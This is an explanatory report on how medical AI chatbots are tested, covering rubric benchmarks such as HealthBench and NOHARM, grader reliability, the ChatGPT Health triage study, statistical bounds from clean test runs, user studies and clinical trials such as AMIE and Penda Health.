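Physicians then write a rubric for each case, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is sweating and feels pressure in his chest. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Asks about breathlessness and pain in the arm or jaw | +4 |
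| Explains why the symptoms may be serious | +3 |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +3 |
| Suggests that it is probably indigestion | −8 |

The usual score is the points earned divided by the 20 points available. An answer that only tells him to call an ambulance gets 50%, and so does one that asks good questions, explains the danger and warns him not to drive but never mentions an ambulance. An average score therefore cannot replace a separate count of the most dangerous failures.

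Physicians can check each answer against the rubric, but a benchmark with thousands of cases would take them months, so most builders use another language model as the grader. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a model's scores agreed more with physicians' scores when it checked one rubric criterion at a time (a correlation of 0.54) than when it gave each answer an overall mark (0.26).

### HealthBench and its successor

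The best-known benchmark of this type is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and asking for missing context. In 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for the newer o3. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%.

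OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats by clinicians. The software company Vellum relayed the scores from the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September: 63.4% for Astra, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for the later Claude Fable 5.1. A newer model can evidently score lower than its predecessor. These figures are provisional. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), HealthBench values were corrected on 22 September after a misconfiguration. Both companies have also released newer models since.

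A score of 63% means that the answers earned 63% of the points, after an adjustment for length. The lost points could be for anything from a missed emergency to a missing explanation, so the score does not mean that 37% of the answers were dangerous.

OpenAI also sells the product that its benchmark measures. In June, OpenAI described a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free model in ChatGPT, above the physician-written ones. The comparison covered 3,500 reviewed responses, which is a reasonable number for judging typical quality but much less informative about failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations.

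Outside organisations also publish scores, such as Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*. Claude Fable 5.2 currently ranks first on it with 65, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon is second with 60. The index combines tests of medical knowledge, work with long patient records, office tasks, general reasoning and hallucination. It could help a hospital choose a model for paperwork, but none of its components directly measures whether a chatbot tells a patient with an emergency to go to hospital.

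One component tests models with questions about long patient records and scores accuracy and completeness separately. The best accuracy score that Artificial Analysis reports is 98.9%, while the best completeness score, from a different model, is only 64.8%. A developer that reported only accuracy would make its model look much better than it is, because readers would not see how much it omits.

### How reliable the graders are

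Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings. The rate was higher for emergency referrals (25.8%) and highest for whether the chatbot should have asked for more context (30.0%), both of which matter a great deal for safety.

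Most of the variation in physicians' judgements was specific to the case. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4% of it. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds of disagreement, but missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled them. Better-written cases would therefore help, but only a little, since Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that these gaps explain only about 3% of the disagreement.

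AI graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 reached 0.709 on HealthBench. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians. Such results, which developers sometimes present as proof that the grader is reliable, also show that the physician grading used as the standard is inconsistent.

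The choice of grader can change the result. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma scored one model 6.4 points below OpenAI's published figure on one part of HealthBench, but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on another. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a wellness benchmark on which a new grader changed the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. The effect was smaller in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online consultations, where average scores from three AI graders differed by less than 3%, although this check used only one model's answers. A developer should name its grader and use the same one when comparing versions.

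*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of AI models to grade medical harm. A jury can catch one model's mistakes, but its members may all make the same ones. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made AI graders agree more with one another but not with humans. Unanimous grades from AI models are therefore weak evidence that a physician would agree.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 50 of which are dangerous, and the grader catches all 50 but also flags 2% of the safe ones. The grader then flags 249 answers, about four-fifths of which are false alarms. Physicians should read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the others to find out what the grader misses.

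### NOHARM and the weighting of harm

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), by a team based largely at Stanford and Harvard, measures potential harm directly. Its latest version starts from 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, drawn from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient. Physicians altered the details to hide the patients' identities. Twenty-nine board-certified physicians contributed to the project, according to *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026), a post by a company whose product was among those tested.

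In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the dose with extra medication and a slower drip.

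To build the rubrics, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case and merged the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. Errors on actions rated 1 or 9 count as severe, but only if all three physicians independently judged the harm severe.

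The main score gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. If a case has one appropriate action of severe importance, two of moderate importance and four of mild importance, the total is 44 points. A plan with only the most important action gets 24 points for completeness, while a plan with all the others but not that one gets 20. This avoids the problem in the chest pain rubric above. However, the researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, and nobody established that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

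The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools generally did better than the language models. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system did.

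These rates are per case, so a plan with three severe errors counts once. They describe the harm that could happen if a doctor treated the AI's plan as complete and followed it without further thought, not how often patients were actually injured. The grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, which raises the rates, while the unanimity rule for severe harm lowers them.

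The doctors' questions were also harder than those most patients ask, so the rates don't apply to consumer chatbots. For patients' questions, *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 questions were unsafe. The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

Press reports blurred most of these distinctions. An earlier version of the paper gave a maximum of 22.2%, which was the worst performer's figure. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) attributed it to "top LLMs" and described the subject as health-related chats. PPC Land also attributed it to the best models. It then reported that these models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40, without explaining that one case can contain several errors.

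Companies also read the results selectively. AMBOSS announced that its clinical tool ranked first, with a main score of 86.15%, while Doximity announced that it had outranked OpenEvidence and the frontier models. The differences in severe harm among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so a hospital should not use them to choose a tool.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

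OpenAI launched the first version of ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and an independent team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026, Nature Medicine) describes the test. The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 resulting vignettes under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

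The result that made the news was that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) is a typical headline. The figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, and those 64 responses covered only two conditions:

| Condition | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (16%) |
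| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (added later) | 128 | 0 |

The team added the last row after a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies. Over all six conditions, the rate is 17%, but this is no better an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general, because it depends just as much on which conditions the team chose.

The asthma result is still serious. ChatGPT Health repeatedly described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The authors suggest that the model recognised classic emergencies but failed when the danger lay in how the illness was progressing. Two conditions are not enough to confirm that explanation, but it gives developers a specific hazard to test for.

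ChatGPT Health also over-triaged people who could safely stay at home in 64.8% of responses. Digital Health wrongly reported that the chatbot told these people to seek immediate care. Over-triage in this study included advice to see a doctor within weeks. The rate was 34% with laboratory results or examination findings and 95% without them, and most people at home can report only their symptoms.

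The reviewers' other criticisms, which Nature Medicine published with the paper, were mostly about the format. Real users write long, untidy messages and don't have to ask the chatbot to choose one of four letters. In an open conversation, the chatbot might have hedged or asked a question. One reviewer also argued that people with true emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

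Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed a standard format to isolate the effect of each factor, and that HealthBench also relies on scenarios that physicians devised. They agreed to call the study a stress test and listed the forced choice as a limitation. But they argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real users would supply less complete information. That claim is too strong, because the study tested neither the effect of messier messages, which could raise the error rates, nor the effect of letting the chatbot ask questions, which could lower them.

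According to the British GP magazine Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. Both points are fair. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times, so the results describe January's product. But neither explains why ChatGPT Health was still failing at launch on an asthma case it got wrong 28 times out of 32.

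The team also tested whether a banner with a link to a crisis line appeared when users described suicidal thoughts. It ran 14 vignettes 16 times each, and the banner never appeared in ten of the vignettes. In one scenario, the banner appeared every time when the message contained only symptoms, but never when normal laboratory results were added. It was also less reliable when users mentioned a method of suicide than in one scenario where they did not. The test did not assess the wording of the chatbot's answers, which may still have urged the person to get help. But a safeguard that disappears because of normal laboratory results is clearly faulty, and a developer could have found this fault with a few dozen messages.

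### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose that a developer runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

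| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, which is only the highest rate the test hasn't ruled out. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

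With a large audience, the remaining 1% can be many people. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users described an emergency (an invented share), there would be 23,000 emergencies a week. A developer whose chatbot passed all 300 emergency tests could not rule out 230 missed emergencies a week. The rule also applies to each hazard separately. If the 300 tests were split equally among ten types of emergency, each type would have only 30 tests, and the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 10%.

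Small comparisons have a similar weakness. The evidence for a Chinese medical model in *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with junior doctors on 30 medication-safety vignettes. Senior clinicians rated the model's answers higher for medication safety, with no significant difference in correctness. According to the abstract, the model "matches" the doctors on correctness, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a meaningful difference. Even 30 flawless answers would be consistent with a dangerous error in one case out of ten.

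The $3/n$ rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and developers can easily overlook independence. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but these are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a model that does badly on one version tends to do badly on the others. The paper puts the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error, as developers should.

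The 128 correct responses in the ChatGPT Health study are an extreme example of the problem because they cover only four conditions. If the responses were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. But success on four randomly chosen conditions would still be consistent with failure on about half of all emergency conditions.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A chatbot's answers vary between runs, so each case needs several. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions, scores each answer from 0 (no harm) to 4 and repeats some scenarios five times. On one emergency scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus averaged 0.2, which suggests one flawed answer and four good ones, so a single run would probably have missed the flaw.

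Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. The questions are in 136 groups of four, each with one question and three variants that need the same skill. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. They then calculated how often a model answers one question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

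| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Astra and Opus are less than seven points apart on a single try but 29 points apart on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable, since one mistake in 16 fails the whole group. Neon's score would fall to about 59% if its mistakes were spread evenly at random, but it stays at 86% because they are concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. Testing each question once will find the consistent failures but miss many of the occasional ones.

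Rewording test questions matters as much as repeating them. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In those cases, a tester who used only one version would have had a three in four chance of missing the problem. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the detail that made this one different. A medical chatbot could make the same mistake with a heart attack that begins as an aching jaw.

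The method carries over easily to medicine. For each serious hazard, a developer can write the case in several ways, including vague and misspelled versions, run each version several times, and report how often the chatbot passes all of them. The percentages don't carry over, because Kelly and colleagues kept questions that some model had already got wrong, and more than half of the questions include a picture. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of groups.

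### Subgroups, unseen cases and pass marks

An overall score can hide a group for which the chatbot is dangerous, so developers should also report results by condition, age, language, race and any other feature that could matter. Each subgroup needs enough cases of its own. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of race on triage, but their best estimate was that Black patients had nearly twice the odds of under-triage. The margin of error ran from half the odds to more than seven times the odds, so the study could not rule out a large racial difference.

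Developers also need test cases that the model was not trained on or adjusted to pass. Published benchmarks can end up in training data, and a developer that keeps fixing its chatbot until it passes one set of cases will make it good at that set, but not necessarily at others. The NOHARM team released 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. It then built two systems to cheat by using the released answers. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models evaluated in the study showed this pattern. A developer can also keep cases private by having outside physicians write a final set that its engineers never see.

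The test settings should match what users get. Many models can spend more or less computing effort on reasoning before they answer. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, lowering this effort reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for 16 correct answers from 68% to 35%. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-6 Astra were "the maximum at any effort", so they are of very little use to someone on a lower setting. OpenAI has a better practice for safety tests, and says it ran those for its August update of GPT-5.6, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting because most use happens there.

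The developer should write down the cases, grader, settings, number of runs and pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it could choose a pass mark to fit the results. The mark should apply to each serious hazard separately, so that high scores for politeness cannot offset missed heart attacks. It should also limit over-triage, or a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would pass. For the chest pain entry, the mark could be no misses in the 600 cases, or at most one in about 950.

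The plan must also state what happens after a failed test, because repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose a chatbot misses 1% of emergencies, and the developer requires it to handle 300 emergency cases without a miss. It has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes only trivial changes and tries again with new cases each time, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. A developer that reports a pass should therefore also report how many attempts it made and what it changed between them.

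## Testing with patients and clinicians

A chatbot can answer every written test case correctly and still fail in use, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the facts that matter. Patients leave out symptoms that seem irrelevant, and they may misread the answer or ignore it. Clinicians may accept a wrong answer from a tool that is usually right.

Doctors get the missing facts by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

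OpenAI had criticised the ChatGPT Health triage study as unlike typical use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes two replications of that study and concludes that the format of a test affects the results, but it rejects the simple claim that natural conversation "rescues" the model's triage. A developer therefore can't dismiss a bad result on written cases by arguing that real conversations are different, unless it has tested those too.

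### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 UK adults recruited online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

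The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants answered as if the scenario had happened to them, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

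| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than chatbot users (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference from chatbot users |

People using a chatbot were worse at identifying conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

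When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average, but the transcripts show that they did so in only about 69% of conversations with participants. In half of those conversations, participants then left the relevant condition out of their own answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so they evidently struggled to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

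Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

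Clear wording matters because many patients find medical information hard to use. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a survey published in 2006 found that 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. An answer that mentions both home remedies and the emergency department may include the right advice but leave these readers unsure what to do.

The study has two main limitations. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, and a person in real pain might describe the symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse. The models are also more than two years old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. Current chatbots may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, so the 34.5% is not an estimate of how people do with them. But a developer can't infer from a high score on written cases that people will do well with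 its chatbot.

### Chatbots that lead the interview

If patients leave out important facts, a chatbot can ask for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

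The four versions that interviewed users were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. They included the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions in about three-quarters of cases. A standard list of medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own, so even a developer with few resources could adopt this safeguard.

The evidence on accuracy comes only from the 1,228 participants (fewer than one in ten) who later reported a clinician's diagnosis. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and a correct diagnosis in a list of five does not mean that the user understood it or sought the right care. Interviewing looks like a good way to obtain missing facts, but it is unclear how much it helps people who misread or ignore the answer.

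### Can simulated patients replace real ones?

Developers can also have a second language model play the patient. This is cheap, puts nobody at risk, and can produce thousands of conversations overnight.

To test whether such simulations predict what real people do, Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

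The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher for the course of action. For naming a condition, the researchers found no relationship. The margins of error are wide, so a modest relationship is possible. Newer models may also imitate patients better.

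Human actors are more realistic than simulated patients but more expensive. Google has used actors to test AMIE, its conversational system for diagnosis and treatment. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists judged that AMIE managed 100 simulated cases no worse than 21 primary care doctors did. However, actors follow a script. In a later study of AMIE with real patients, two had to leave because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given the clinic (a pregnancy-related problem in one case, mental health in the other).

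Simulated patients are good for finding faults. If a chatbot fails to ask a simulated patient about pregnancy, the developer should fix the fault without waiting for it to happen with a real patient. But passing a simulated test is weak evidence that a chatbot will be safe for real people. A developer that wants to rely on simulations should first show that they predict results with real people, in scenarios that were not used to tune the simulation.

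### The ladder of evidence

Developers can approach real use in steps, starting with the ones that put no patient at risk.

| Step | Failures it can reveal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Failing to ask for missing facts; agreeing with a mistaken user; advice that drifts | Computing time and some clinicians' time | How real people describe symptoms and act on answers |
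| Usability tests with invented cases | Misread or ignored answers; confusing screens | Small fees and a few weeks | Fear, pain and rare failures |
| Retrospective cases, using past patients' records | Omissions; missed diagnoses; worse answers for some groups | Access to records, privacy work, physicians' time | Facts that nobody recorded, including answers to the chatbot's own questions |
| Shadow deployment | Errors and false alarms on the current mix of patients; technical faults | Connection to live systems and staff to review the output | Whether anyone would follow the advice |
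| Supervised use | Unexpected requests; distress; errors that need correcting at once | A clinician's time for every conversation | Rare harms, and what happens without the supervisor |
| Randomised trial | Whether people do better or worse than they would have otherwise | Often thousands of patients, and months of work | Rare harms and later versions of the product |

Usability tests are cheaper than many developers might expect. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the researchers' time cost far more.

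In shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. This suits a tool that reads a clinician's notes, but it works badly for a chatbot that talks to patients, because each message depends on the last. If the chatbot generates a question that the real clinician did not ask, the patient never sees it and cannot answer.

### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's first study of AMIE in a clinic and is a good example of supervised use. In Boston, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or asked to stop. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its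 first choice was right in 56%.

The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which by the $3/n$ rule is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study was a very limited test of under-triage. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes an ongoing nationwide randomised study with the healthcare company Included Health, which may provide a larger test.

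Tao and colleagues' trial of PreA is probably the strongest 2026 comparison of a patient-facing chatbot with usual care. Basu (2026) reviews it in detail in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*. PreA interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the doctor. The trial randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or receive usual care.

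Consultations fell from 4.41 minutes with usual care to 3.14 minutes among patients who used PreA without help from staff. On five-point scales, doctors' ratings of care coordination rose from 1.73 to 3.69, and patients' ratings of ease of communication rose from 3.44 to 3.99. Results were about the same when staff helped, which suggests that patients can use PreA by themselves.

Basu points out that the trial did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis or came to harm. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and doctors could easily tell a full report from the control group's, which gave only age and sex. The reduction in consultation time is a more objective result, but it doesn't count the time patients spent with the chatbot, and shorter visits aren't necessarily better. Overall, the trial is good evidence that PreA saves doctors' time, but very weak evidence that it is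 safe.

### The Penda Health studies

The best evidence on a tool for clinicians comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship, fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

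*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in the background for the others without showing them its output. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of patients in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

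OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A more important weakness is that the physicians judged care from written records, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to improve. Better records may therefore explain some of the apparent improvement in care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may help a little, make no difference, or do slight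 harm.

The tool again led to better notes, and reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. A patient with a mild infection usually recovers even if the clinician makes a mistake, so a real reduction in errors might hardly change the failure rate, though it could still matter a great deal to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer said the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

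Reviewers attributed no harm to the tool during the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Over-trust and ignored advice

Clinicians can trust a tool too much (automation bias) or too little, and Penda's clinicians trusted theirs too little. In the first month, clinicians in the AI group, who saw the alerts, left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those in the shadow group, who did not. Penda then sped up the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the shadow group.

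The later trial found similar behaviour. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. The panel considered the clinicians' decision to follow or overrule the advice unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 521 in which they had not fully followed it.

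Evaluators should look for over-trust when the tool flags no problem, because false reassurance is more likely then than after a red alert, which appears when the tool's output conflicts with the clinician's judgment. In Korom and colleagues' study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits that ended with a green response on diagnosis, so a clinician who took green as proof of a correct diagnosis would often be wrong.

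The PreA team checked for over-trust by testing whether software could distinguish notes by doctors who had seen PreA's report from notes by doctors who had not. It mostly could not, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying the report. Basu considers this weaker evidence than tracking when doctors accepted or rejected PreA's suggestions. A developer can also test over-trust directly by planting known errors in the AI's advice on invented cases, including false green ticks, and counting how many the clinicians catch.

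Clinician review is a safeguard only if the clinician reads the output. In 27% of survey responses in the AMIE study, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to review the conversation or its summary before the appointment. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that researchers should study these hand-offs from AI to clinician, including how much information to give the doctor and in what form. That research matters most for products whose safety case relies on human review.

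### The choice of comparator

The same chatbot can look dangerous or helpful depending on the alternative. Suppose that it sends 85 of every 100 people with an emergency to hospital. If a doctor would send 95, the chatbot misses three times as many emergencies. If people using a search engine would send themselves in 80 cases, and people with no advice in 70, the chatbot is an improvement. (These numbers are invented.)

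The comparisons in several of the studies above are hard to interpret. Breda and colleagues found that their chatbot's diagnoses were more accurate than clinicians', but the clinicians only read the chatbot's conversations and could not ask questions or examine patients. In the AMIE study, raters judged AMIE and the doctors similar on diagnosis and on the safety of their plans, and preferred the doctors' plans on cost and practicality. But the doctors could examine the patient and read AMIE's conversation first, so the study did not compare AMIE with unaided doctors.

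Web search has also become less distinct from chatbot use. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) notes that many search engines now show an AI-written overview above the results as standard, so a control group that searches the web may be using a language model too. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports that patients now ask chatbots where they once used Google, so "usual behaviour" may soon mean using another company's chatbot.

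The fairest comparison is usually with what the user would have done without the chatbot. Someone with a worrying symptom at five in the morning might have searched the web or waited until the surgery opened, but others would have seen a doctor if the chatbot had not advised them to stay at home. A consumer chatbot serves both kinds of user, so its developer should report both comparisons. A developer that advertises its chatbot as equal to a doctor should test that claim against doctors who can question and examine patients as they normally would.

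### When a trial outlasts the model

Developers can reply that a trial takes longer than a model stays in use. Adam Mahdi, a co-author of the Oxford study, compares the testing that chatbots need with clinical trials for new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026). But a medicine stays the same after its trial, while a developer may replace a chatbot's model within months. The Oxford results appeared in Nature Medicine about 16 months after the last participant finished, when the models were already badly out of date.

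This objection is partly right, but most of the delay came after data collection. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks. The Penda trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks. It was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), more than 11 months after enrolment ended. A developer that has its scenarios, protocol and ethical approval ready could repeat an Oxford-style test before each major release and publish the results immediately.

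The AMIE team switched to a faster model after 50 of its 100 patients because the system had become slow. The team expected little loss of quality, but 50 patients per model are too few to check whether rare errors became more common. In trials with patients, a developer could keep a control group running and add each new model as another group, as some drug trials do with new treatments. For high-risk uses, it could also keep the tested version unchanged until the replacement has passed the same tests.

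Some findings also apply to later models. People will probably still leave out symptoms when they use next year's chatbot, and busy clinicians will still ignore alerts. A new version needs new evidence about its accuracy, but the developer can keep an interview or alert design that worked and check that it still works.

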